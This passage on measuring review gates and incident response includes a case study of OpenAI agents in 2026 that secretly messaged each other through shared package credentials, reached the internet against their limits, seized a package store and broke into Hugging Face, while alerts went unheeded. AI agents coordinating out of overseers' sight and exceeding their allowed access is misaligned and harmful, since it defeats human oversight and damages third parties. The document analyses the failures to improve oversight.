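Outcomes are also noisy. Suppose a team ships 1,000 changes a quarter and 2% of them normally cause an incident. If the gate gets worse and the rate rises to 3%, the team will expect 30 incidents instead of 20. But even if the rate stayed at 2%, two quarters would differ by 10 or more incidents over 10% of the time. The team might need a year or more of data to be sure the rate had risen, and in Ontario, data from more than 200,000 operations didn't settle the question. A gate meant to prevent a disaster that would otherwise happen once in ten years can be useless for most of a decade without affecting the incident count.

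Incident counts take little extra work if the team already keeps them, but they can become meaningless once managers reward low numbers, because the easiest way to lower the count is to classify fewer events as incidents. It helps if the people who classify incidents don't work for the team that shipped the change.

### Reasons for approvals and overrides

Reading reviewers' reasons is often the quickest of these methods, since one person can get through dozens in an hour. The reasons show which question each reviewer was answering. "Tests pass" repeats what the CI checks already established, and because it would fit any change, it is no evidence that the reviewer examined this particular one. A reason such as "I checked the old accounts that share a customer number" is specific to the change under review.

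Overrides are worth reading first because they are usually rarer than approvals and each one means that somebody saw a warning and went ahead. It helps to look for warnings that people keep dismissing for the same reason, because either the warning is badly designed or people have stopped taking it seriously.

Once reviewers know that someone reads their reasons, they may write better reasons without reviewing more carefully. To test for this, a team can occasionally pick a change that a reviewer approved the day before and ask her, without notice, to explain what it does. This takes five minutes, and her answer is harder to fake than a written comment.

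### OpenAI's early alerts

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had been using shared package credentials to leave each other messages. OpenAI describes how its staff responded.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access. | The activity continued. |
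| June 27 | A monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a systematic search for ways into other machines. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found the message board. | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. |
| July 5 | After the package store failed, responders found that someone had taken control of it at administrator level. | They took it offline, and OpenAI closed the known holes and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. |

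By July 8, agents had reached the internet again, and from July 11 to 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents were probably responsible until July 20, after another alert.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. For the June alert, "failed to act" is more accurate than "missed", because the monitoring tool worked and the responders correctly identified the source of the activity and how the agents were communicating. But the responders apparently weren't required to ask what it meant that agents in separate runs were cooperating to get around their limits.

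OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons. They may have reasoned that hacking is normal in a test of hacking ability, so the alert had an innocent explanation. The July response also made sense as a repair, and OpenAI told the software's developer about the flaw. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand why the message board mattered, so OpenAI fixed the holes and restarted the agents, and the agents found new holes.

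These signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, and stopping every evaluation that triggered one might have prevented a great deal of research. But the company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If somebody outside the on-call team had read the decisions to let runs continue each week, they would have had about two chances to question the June decision before the break-in.

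Under OpenAI's new rules, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity by default unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June, the responders had established that the activity was real, so this rule would have required them to pause the run if the alert had ranked as severe enough. OpenAI is also defining which behaviours people must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and who decides whether to pause or resume work. These rules will cover warnings from employees as well as from monitoring tools, which matters because a team made the first sighting in May.

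The 30-minute rule could also become an empty routine if responders who want to keep an experiment running get used to declaring false positives. OpenAI plans to add tripwires and automated probes that regularly test whether its technical controls work. It could also test the responders by staging an alert with no innocent explanation and seeing whether anyone pauses the run.
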